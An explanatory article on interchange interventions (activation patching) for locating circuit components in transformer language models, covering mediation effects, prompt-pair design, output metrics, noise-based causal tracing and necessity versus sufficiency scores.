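# Interchange intervention testing for locating circuit components in language models

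## Circuits, components and the need for intervention

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on one input, replaces the value of one internal part with the value it had on a different input, and records how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, use the method mainly on language models, to find which parts produce a given behaviour. Experiments are necessary because nobody specifies what each part does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process and need not understand the mechanisms it produces.

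### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated logits.

Between input and output, the model keeps one running vector per token position. This is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers standing for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, leaving out normalisation steps, as:

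- x_mid = x + attention(x)
- x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both blocks add their outputs to the stream, so the final vector at a position is the embedding plus the output of every block. The unembedding matrix then converts this sum into logits.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the residual stream at the current position into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at each available position (the current one and those before it) into a key vector. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and applies softmax to get weights that sum to one. The value matrix produces a value vector for each available position, and the head averages these vectors using the weights. The output matrix maps the average back into the residual stream. The queries and keys determine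 which positions the head draws on, while the values and the output matrix determine what it copies from them.

MLP blocks work on one position at a time, and only attention moves information between positions. An MLP block multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The intermediate values are the activations of the block's neurons. Newer models encode word order differently and often add a gate to the MLP, as Zhang and colleagues note, but they keep the additive stream. A component here is any part of the model that an experimenter can overwrite, whether a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in activation space.

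### Circuits and the running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph. Its nodes are the terms of the computation, such as heads and embeddings, and its edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for a behaviour that a researcher has chosen beforehand, so the same head can belong to the circuit for one task and be irrelevant to another.

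Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, which has become the standard test case. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The model makes this prediction at the final "to", several positions after the only occurrence of "Mary", so at least one attention head has to move information about the name to that position.

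Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because softmax exponentiates, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, since every other token in the vocabulary also receives some probability. The logit difference depends only on the two names' logits, so it isolates the choice between them, which is the behaviour being studied. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

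### Why decoding is not enough

Researchers can look for information inside a model with less compute by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as the tense of its main verb. If the probe predicts tense well, the activations carry information about tense, but the model may not use it.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One hidden unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *i* + *j* + *k*, and another holds *k*. The output copies only the unit with the full sum. A probe on the unit holding *i* + *j* reads that subtotal perfectly. But if we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite that unit with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), the output stays at 6. It would change to 9 + 3 = 12 if the network built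 its answer from the subtotal.

Trained networks have the same gap. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs so that tense could not help with the task. Probes on one such model still distinguished past from present about 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did no better on a model whose training data mixed the tenses. A representation can hold a property simply because its inputs did, and much of the tense information here came from the pretrained word vectors. Starting the same architecture from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy to about 61%.

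In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from the representations of BERT, an early transformer, to see how much worse its word predictions became. They found that how well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to those predictions.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, yet deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from the point of prediction to the bracket that needed closing reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. These models had two layers with one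 head each, so the result may not carry over to large ones. Further interventions indicated that the decodable directions help to compute where attention goes, so it is safer to call them "not necessary" than "unused".

A probe can also miss activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, replacing some middle-layer activations changed the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. A probe could read the count accurately from final-layer activations at the same image positions, but these had no influence on the answer. Selecting activations by probe accuracy would therefore have kept the final-layer ones and discarded the middle-layer ones.

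Inspecting the probe more closely does not solve the problem. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. The features best aligned with the probe's weights did not reliably drive the model's answers. Choosing features by their activations as well as their alignment flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as choosing by alignment alone. Finding this out required an intervention. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses.

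An intervention can settle questions that a probe cannot because the experimenter controls the comparison. Two runs share the same weights and prompt and differ in one activation, so any change in the output comes from that activation. Medical researchers cannot make this comparison because they never observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that researchers can produce a model's output under any conditions they like. The inference is weaker when the output doesn't change, since another component may have compensated.

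### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. A prompt can affect the answer through a given component, called the mediator, or directly, which here means by any route that avoids that component. Vig and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease directly, but it also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin is a mediator because it affects the disease too.

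Their own example is the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rose to 13.1. Three quantities follow:

- The total effect is the whole change that results from editing the prompt. Vig and colleagues express it as a proportion, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- The direct effect is the change that results from editing the prompt while holding the component at its "nurse" value.
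- The indirect effect is the change that results from leaving the prompt at "nurse" and giving the component its "man" value.

The last of these is an interchange intervention.

The direct and indirect effects do not generally add up to the total effect, although Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did. In an invented example, a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, gives a logit difference of 4, and a corrupted prompt, which changes the detail that drives the behaviour, gives 0. Putting one component's clean activation into the corrupted run gives 1, and putting its corrupted activation into the clean run gives 2. Measured from the corrupted run, the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 2, out of a total of 4. The remaining 1 appears only when the component and the rest of the model both carry clean information. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse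 of Multiple Mediators*, call this remainder the interaction and show that total = direct + indirect + interaction. They attribute the near-additivity in part of the earlier work to its prompts, which differed in a single pronoun and so changed the activations very little. They also point out that the third arrow is present for every component in a transformer, because the residual stream always carries information around the component.

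The indirect effect in the invented example is 4 − 2 = 2, not 1, when measured from the clean run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues reserve "natural indirect effect" for the 2 and call the 1 the "pure indirect effect", whereas Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the 1.

Circuit researchers also treat a head as the cause instead of the mediator. Wang and colleagues study how a head affects the logits, with later heads as the mediators. The head's direct effect is then its influence on the logits that doesn't pass through later heads, and its indirect effect is the influence that does.

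### Where the method came from and what people call it

Researchers had edited the internal states of language models before 2020, but two papers published that year gave the operation its current form. Vig and colleagues treated attention heads and neurons as mediators of gender bias in GPT-2. On one set of pronoun sentences, intervening on 10 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all 144 heads.

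Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, coined the term "interchange intervention" for a different purpose, testing whether BERT followed a particular algorithm for entailment under negation ("dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance"). The algorithm first works out how two words are related, then reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". Probes could decode the word relation at 34 of the 36 places tested, which is little evidence of where BERT used it. So they chose one place and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. BERT's answers changed as the algorithm predicts within four groups of examples, the largest containing 98 of the 2,678, which partially supports the hypothesis that BERT follows the algorithm.

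The 2021 paper with the adding network formalized this kind of test. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) later brought mediation analysis and most of the related techniques under one set of definitions. In their terms, the base is the input the model runs on during the swap, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement activation.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several names for the same basic operation. Some of them also have narrower meanings:

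| Name | Narrower meaning, if any |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | None; the usual general term |
| Interchange intervention | None for the operation itself, though it often comes with a hypothesis about what the component encodes |
| Resample ablation | Corrupted activations go into the clean run |
| Causal tracing | Clean activations go into a run whose input embeddings carry added random noise; some writers mean any clean-into-corrupted swap |
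| Causal mediation analysis | The wider statistical framework, including direct effects |

"Causal tracing" is the most confusing term. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 for their noise-based study of factual recall, and others later applied it more broadly. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term. They also call the base the "destination", a usage unrelated to the positions between which attention moves information.

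## How an activation swap is carried out

A basic swap takes two prompts and three runs of the model. Suppose the base is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome", and the source is "The Louvre is in", which should give "Paris". The steps for testing one attention head are:

1. Run the model on the source and store the head's output at each token position.
2. Run the model on the base without changing anything, and record the logits.
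3. Run the model on the base again. When the computation reaches the head, overwrite its output with the stored one.
4. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
5. Compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from step 2.
6. Repeat with other pairs of prompts, average the results, and move on to the next head.

Because of step 4, the measured change combines the head's direct and indirect effects on the logits. The swap doesn't change earlier layers or the other heads in the same layer, but every later block receives a residual stream containing the Louvre version of the head's output. Later heads may then attend to different positions, and later MLP blocks may produce different outputs.

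The first two runs on each pair can be reused for every head, but each head needs its own third run. Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs therefore takes 14,400 swapped runs and 200 ordinary ones. Either prompt can be the base, and this choice determines whether the swap tests if a component is necessary or if it is sufficient.

### The pair decides what is tested

The activations on "The Colosseum is in" reflect many facts about the prompt, including its language, the landmark it names, and that it concerns a location. A swap changes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of pair selects one of these facts:

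- Pairing the prompt with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, so the swap locates components that identify the landmark or recall its city.
- Pairing it with "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language and keeps the landmark, so the components that recall the city may show no effect.
- Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" changes the requested attribute, so the swap locates components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

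They give a similar breakdown for indirect object identification, with a clean prompt whose answer is "Mary".

| Change | Names in order | What the swap can locate |
|---|---|---|
| None | John, Mary, John | – |
| New names, same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Other person gives | John, Mary, Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Two names exchanged throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The indirect object's name only, since it still comes second |
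| No name repeated | John, Mary, Alice | Components that depend on one name occurring twice |
| All names new and different | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads are detected, and using only one kind can miss a large part of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran the task on GPT-2 small with two kinds of corrupted prompt and swapped in each head's clean output. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected five heads that help the model. These included only one of the circuit's three main name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, but three of its four S-inhibition heads, which keep the name movers from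 copying the repeated name. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and left the second "John" alone, they detected all three main name movers and no other helpful heads.

Swapping activations doesn't detect components that treat both prompts alike. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Some components may recognize that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country. The model needs them, but their activations are nearly the same on both prompts, so swapping them changes almost nothing. A null result on this pair therefore doesn't establish whether such components matter. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt changes for exploring a model, since they show what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a proposed circuit.

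Several sources for the same base can separate facts that a single pair would leave tangled together. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. In the base the number was above 5, so the answer was "dog". They used three sources:

- a number that fails the condition, so the answer is "cat"
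- the same number with "dog" and "cat" exchanged in the rule, so the condition holds but the answer is "cat"
- both changes together, so the condition fails but the answer is "dog"

Each swap overwrote the residual stream at the last token in a single layer. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, swaps at layer 22 transferred whether the condition held. The source with only the rule exchanged never changed the answer. The source with both changes turned "dog" into "cat" in nearly every case, even though the model's answer to that source was itself "dog". One layer later the pattern reversed, and the swaps transferred the answer word. The first source could not distinguish these cases, because its condition fails and its answer is also "cat".

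Many researchers also filter their pairs by whether the model answers correctly, since a wrong answer leaves no correct behaviour to trace. Thavarasa and Sukumar discarded an item if the model got any of its four prompts wrong. This filtering limits the results to cases where the model succeeds, and sometimes few prompts remain. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of a model with several parallel residual streams, only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed such a check.

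### Lining up the tokens

Each stored activation belongs to a token position. Copying the activation at position 3 of the source into position 3 of the base makes sense only if the two positions play the same role. If "Colosseum" takes three tokens and "Louvre" takes two, every later word is one position further along in the prompt with "Colosseum".

The easiest solution is to keep only pairs of equal token length. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models use cues in the spelling of drug names, kept 168 sets of four prompts whose drug names and full texts matched in token count. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) swaps activations only for prompts corrupted by misspelling or replacing words, because dropping or inserting words changes the length. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about bar charts, built its dataset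 using replacement words with the same token count and positions as the originals. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) matched the number of words, which is a looser requirement because words differ in how many tokens they take.

When two prompts differ in length, a swap needs a map between their token positions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts with labelled sections, such as the situation and the task. It matches the labels first and then interpolates between them, so the middle of a ten-token section corresponds to the middle of a fourteen-token one. Interpolation can still pair unrelated words. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a schema for the whole dataset, which marks the spans that have a similar meaning in every example. This takes more preparation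 but matches text by meaning instead of by relative position.

Positions before the first token that differs between the two runs need no test. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations at these positions are identical in both runs. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) omits them for this reason. In the Colosseum example, the activations at "The" are the same in both runs, but those at "is" and "in" can differ even though the words don't, because these tokens come after the landmark and can attend to it.

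### Choosing what to overwrite

In each layer, an experimenter can overwrite the residual stream before the attention block, after the MLP block or between the two. They can also overwrite only the output of either block, or smaller targets such as attention heads, neurons and directions in activation space. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components after finding which layers and positions matter.

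Overwriting the residual stream at every position in a layer is uninformative, because all later computation starts from that stream and the model just reproduces its output on the source. Researchers therefore overwrite the stream at one or a few positions, and the results depend on which positions they choose. Bhattacharyya and Wein asked Llama 3 to choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning". The source used "so" instead of "yet". Swapping attention outputs at the conjunction affected the answer in early to middle layers, while swapping them at the final token affected it in later middle layers.

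Niu and colleagues made a similar comparison within images. They raised or lowered a bar in a chart by one axis tick, ran the model on the altered chart, and restored the original activations for part of the bar. In Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, restoring the activations around the changed top recovered 78% of the model's original preference on average. Restoring those for the unchanged body recovered 33%, so positions where the image had not changed also carried some of the information.

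The point within a head where the swap is made also matters. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) overwrites a head's weighted average of value vectors, just before the output matrix. Many newer models share key and value matrices among several heads, which makes it awkward to intervene on one head's keys or values alone. A swap can also be partial. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* mixes the two activations, using 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the source value.

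Experimenters can overwrite several components in one run, which helps when each has only a small effect. Larger sets are also more likely to change the output by chance, so they need a control. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines cases where a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt suggests a different one. Giving three early heads the activations they had without the suggestion restored the correct answer in 17 of 76 cases. Doing the same to three random heads from the same region restored it in 10, so much of the apparent effect was not specific to the chosen heads.

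As a second control, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* keeps the same heads but also takes activations from prompts that follow the same rule with different tokens. If these activations work as well as the original ones, the heads must be supplying something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

### Measuring the output

The logit difference is the most common measure of a swap's effect. In the Colosseum example, it is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", so it should be negative on the base and positive on the source. Many researchers divide the change the swap causes by the gap between the two unmodified runs. A value of 0 then means no effect, and 1 means the swap had as much effect as changing the whole prompt.

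The obvious alternative measure is the probability of "Paris", which can give a different ranking of components. In the invented example below, all tokens other than the two cities combined count as one token with a logit of 4.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no swap | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.6% |
| Swap head A | 2 | 4 | −2 | 6.3% |
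| Swap head B | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 4.6% |

Head A makes the model more likely to name a city but doesn't affect which one. Head B changes the choice of city. A ranks first when effects are measured by probability, but it has no effect on the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly for this reason.

A comparable shift appeared in real data, where the apparent importance of the last token of a subject, such as a landmark, depended heavily on the measure. The test compared swapping MLP outputs at that token with swapping them at the subject's middle tokens in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference.

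Researchers who measure a swap's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Two heads in the indirect object circuit lower the correct name's logit. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, that name already had an average probability of only 0.03, so no swap could reduce the average by more than 0.03. Swapping one of these heads reduced it by 0.022, too little to meet the detection cutoff. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and Zhang and Nanda detected both heads with it.

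Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can move toward "Paris" even when the swap carried no information about Paris. If the base run strongly favours "Rome", a swap that merely damages the model will make all tokens more equally likely, and "Rome" will lose the most. Checking each logit separately reveals the problem.

Some studies count how often the answer flips. The result is easy to understand, but it depends on a threshold. If a swap moves the logit difference from −2 to −0.1 on every pair, the flip rate is 0%, but if it moves the difference to +0.1, the rate is 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider such measures better suited to confirming a circuit than to finding its parts. To guard against damage, Thavarasa and Sukumar count a flip only if the two allowed answers have a combined probability of at least 30%. With this rule, overwriting the activation with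 a random vector of matching size produced flips in only about 2% of cases. They also report a graded measure based on the logit difference.

When researchers are not interested in a particular pair of answers, they can compare the whole output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *Ablate and Rescue* uses this measure because its model rarely gave the correct fact. The divergence is sensitive to any change in the output, including changes irrelevant to the behaviour under study.

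The procedure is simplest when the answer is one token, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) observes that almost all work in the field has used such tasks. For longer answers, some researchers score only the first token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for country names. This fails when the rival answers start with the same token, as "35" and "37" do if a model splits numbers into digits.

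Niu and colleagues instead score each complete answer. They supply its tokens one by one, regardless of what the model would have generated, and add up the log-probability the model assigns to each token given those before it. The difference between the two answers' totals measures the model's preference between them. For single-token answers, this equals the logit difference because the softmax denominators cancel.

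Scoring fixed text keeps the runs comparable, but it doesn't show what the model would write. Letting the model generate text does show this, but the comparison is less controlled. Once the swapped run produces a different word, all later words follow a different text, so their differences no longer come from the swap alone. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses both approaches to study models that behave badly in general after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. It ranks the heads using fixed pairs of good and bad responses to 50 prompts, then tests the chosen heads on text generated from nine other prompts.

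### Random noise in place of a second prompt

One influential version of the method adds noise to the original prompt instead of using a second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to investigate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on a factual prompt and stored its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject ("Space Needle"), and restored some of the stored activations to see whether the correct answer returned. This procedure is the original meaning of "causal tracing". It works on any prompt with a known subject, so researchers don't have to write a matching second prompt.

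Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and drew it ten times for each prompt. Weaker noise, with one standard deviation, did too little damage for them to measure any recovery. Over 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the output of a single MLP block had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of blocks in ten adjacent layers together. This worked best at the last token of the subject, where restoring the layers around layer 17 raised the average probability to 15.0%. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token. There were exceptions, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric, for which the decisive activations were at "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

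Zhang and Nanda tested how much this pattern depends on the noise. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal token counts, they compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with another real subject. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, where it hardly stood out. Restoring several layers together also sharpened the peak. With noise, it was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Layers may jointly do something that no single layer does, so the result should be attributed to the whole block rather than the layer at its centre.

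Replacement sometimes gave a sharper result than noise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as concentrated as noise did. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a date with a later year, the two methods picked out mostly different heads. The heads found by replacement agreed much better with earlier circuit studies.

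Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information, because it produces embeddings unlike any in the model's training. They found some evidence for this in the indirect object circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers placed 58% of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced a name, these heads attended just as strongly to the other name. With noise, they placed 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then brought back the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the earlier results were illusory. They recommend replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when there is no suitable replacement of the same length.

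Researchers have largely followed this advice, and by 2024 few were still using noise, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes MIB, a benchmark for methods of locating circuits, which supplies a fixed alternative input for each example so that every method is tested on the same pairs. Some studies still use noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Meng and colleagues' procedure almost unchanged to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how models judge the reliability of a source, adds noise to an analyst's entire presentation. A passage that long seldom has a natural counterpart that matches it token for token.

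## What necessity and sufficiency scores measure

A swap between a clean and a corrupted prompt can go in either direction. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour disappears, the component's clean activation was necessary for it. In denoising, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the component's activation from the clean prompt. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

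Most components have only a partial effect, so researchers use graded scores. For a component C and an output measure m, such as the logit difference:

- Necessity = [m(clean) − m(clean with C from corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]
- Sufficiency = [m(corrupted with C from clean) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Both scores are fractions of the gap in output between the two unmodified runs. In the invented example of direct and indirect effects, that gap was 4. Corrupting the component lowered the output by 2, so its necessity is 0.5, and restoring it raised the output by 1, so its sufficiency is 0.25.

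Dividing by the gap causes problems when the gap is small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. Suppose denoising restores 1 out of a gap of 4 on one pair of prompts, and 0.2 out of a gap of 0.1 on another. The separate scores are 0.25 and 2, which average 1.13, even though the second pair hardly shows the behaviour. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives a more sensible 0.29.

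A component can also account for a large share of an effect that is itself small. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) changed how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how far this shifted a small model, Pythia-410M, towards one of two answer words. When all copies of one symbol came first, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the shift, but the full shift was only 0.24 logits. When the symbols came in random order, the shift was 3.2 logits, and removing 87% of it took about seven heads.

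In the terms of causal mediation, the denominator is the total effect and the numerators are the two indirect effects, for which authors use clashing names. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, match their own names to those of Pearl and the statistician Tyler VanderWeele:

| | Corrupted activation into clean run | Clean activation into corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
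| Direction | Noising | Denoising |
| Score | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| Name in *Slaying the Hydra* | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| VanderWeele's name | Total indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Pearl's name | – | Natural indirect effect |

The only safe way to tell which swap a paper means is to check which prompt the model was running on.

### AND gates and OR gates

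A component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two inputs, A and B, that feed a third component. Each input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. In an additive gate, each input contributes half of the output.

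| Gate | Clean run with A corrupted | Corrupted run with A restored | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B has the same scores as A in every row. Noising one component at a time misses both inputs of the OR gate, and denoising one at a time misses both inputs of the AND gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They searched for circuits once by noising and once by denoising, and labelled a connection AND if only the noising search kept it, OR if only the denoising search did, and additive if both did. They checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. Removing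 one OR connection did little damage. For additive connections, removing a second clearly increased the damage.

On indirect object identification, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. The labels depend on both searches keeping about the same number of connections. If the noising search keeps many more, some additive connections will look like AND connections.

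Some heads in the indirect object circuit come close to these extremes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts in which no name repeats. The heads that help detect a repeated name were AND-like. Noising them lowered the logit difference, but denoising them did almost nothing, because a repetition detector is of little use when the rest of the model is processing a prompt without a repetition. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, was closer to an OR input. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, because the rest of the model largely compensated.

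### Why the two scores differ

Real components usually fall between the gates. Consider an output m = 2a + b + ab, where a and b are the activations of two components, neither of which feeds into the other. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. There are four possible runs:

| a | b | m | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Clean |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Clean with a corrupted, or corrupted with b restored |
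| 1 | 0 | 2 | Clean with b corrupted, or corrupted with a restored |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted |

The gap is 4, and the scores are:

- a: necessity (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, sufficiency (2 − 0)/4 = 0.50
- b: necessity (4 − 2)/4 = 0.50, sufficiency (1 − 0)/4 = 0.25

Necessity exceeds sufficiency by 0.25 for both components. The difference comes from the term ab, which contributes 1 to the output only when both activations are clean. Corrupting either one removes this contribution, so noising includes it in both necessity scores. Restoring only one does not recover it, so denoising includes it in neither sufficiency score. As a result, the necessity scores add up to 1.25 and the sufficiency scores to 0.75.

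Subtracting one formula from the other gives the general rule:

Necessity − sufficiency = [m(clean) − m(clean with C corrupted) − m(corrupted with C restored) + m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

The numerator is the interaction between C and the rest of the model. Here it is 4 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 1, and dividing by 4 gives 0.25. Without the term ab, the output would be 2a + b, the gap would be 3, and necessity and sufficiency would both be 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. The two scores are equal whenever the effects of C and the rest of the model are additive. When the interaction is negative, as in an OR gate, sufficiency is higher than necessity.

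Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how strongly the later computation curves between those points. The scores are therefore closer when the prompts are closely matched. If the corrupted prompt in the example lowered a and b only to 0.5, the gap would shrink from 4 to 2.25, but the interaction from 1 to 0.25. The scores for a would then be 0.67 and 0.56.

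They found the same pattern when they ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each effect. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. For indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt exchanged the two names and 0.509 when it used new names with none repeated. With the new names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Testing in only one direction may lose little when the prompts are very similar, but this result does not carry over to prompts that differ more.

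It may not carry over from artificial models either. Some benchmarks for circuit-finding methods use small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from short programs. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. A method can do well on these networks without having to distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

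### What the words leave out

A swap tests something weaker than the everyday meanings of "necessary" and "sufficient". A component's clean activation already contains the results of the clean computation before it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts contain random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are necessary, while denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient. Restoring either the head or "Peace" alone leaves the other corrupted, but the neuron's clean activation reflects both.

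The extreme case is the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. The next-token logits depend only on this state, so it scores 1 on both measures for every next-token task, and the scores don't show how the model found the answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a case close to this one in a model that tracks parity (whether a running count is odd or even). Restoring the state at the answer position, with only one block left to run, recovered 97.5% of the gap even though every other position still held corrupted information. On a bracket-matching task, the figure was 98.4%. These results show that the answer was present at that point, but the model could have computed it in any of the earlier layers.

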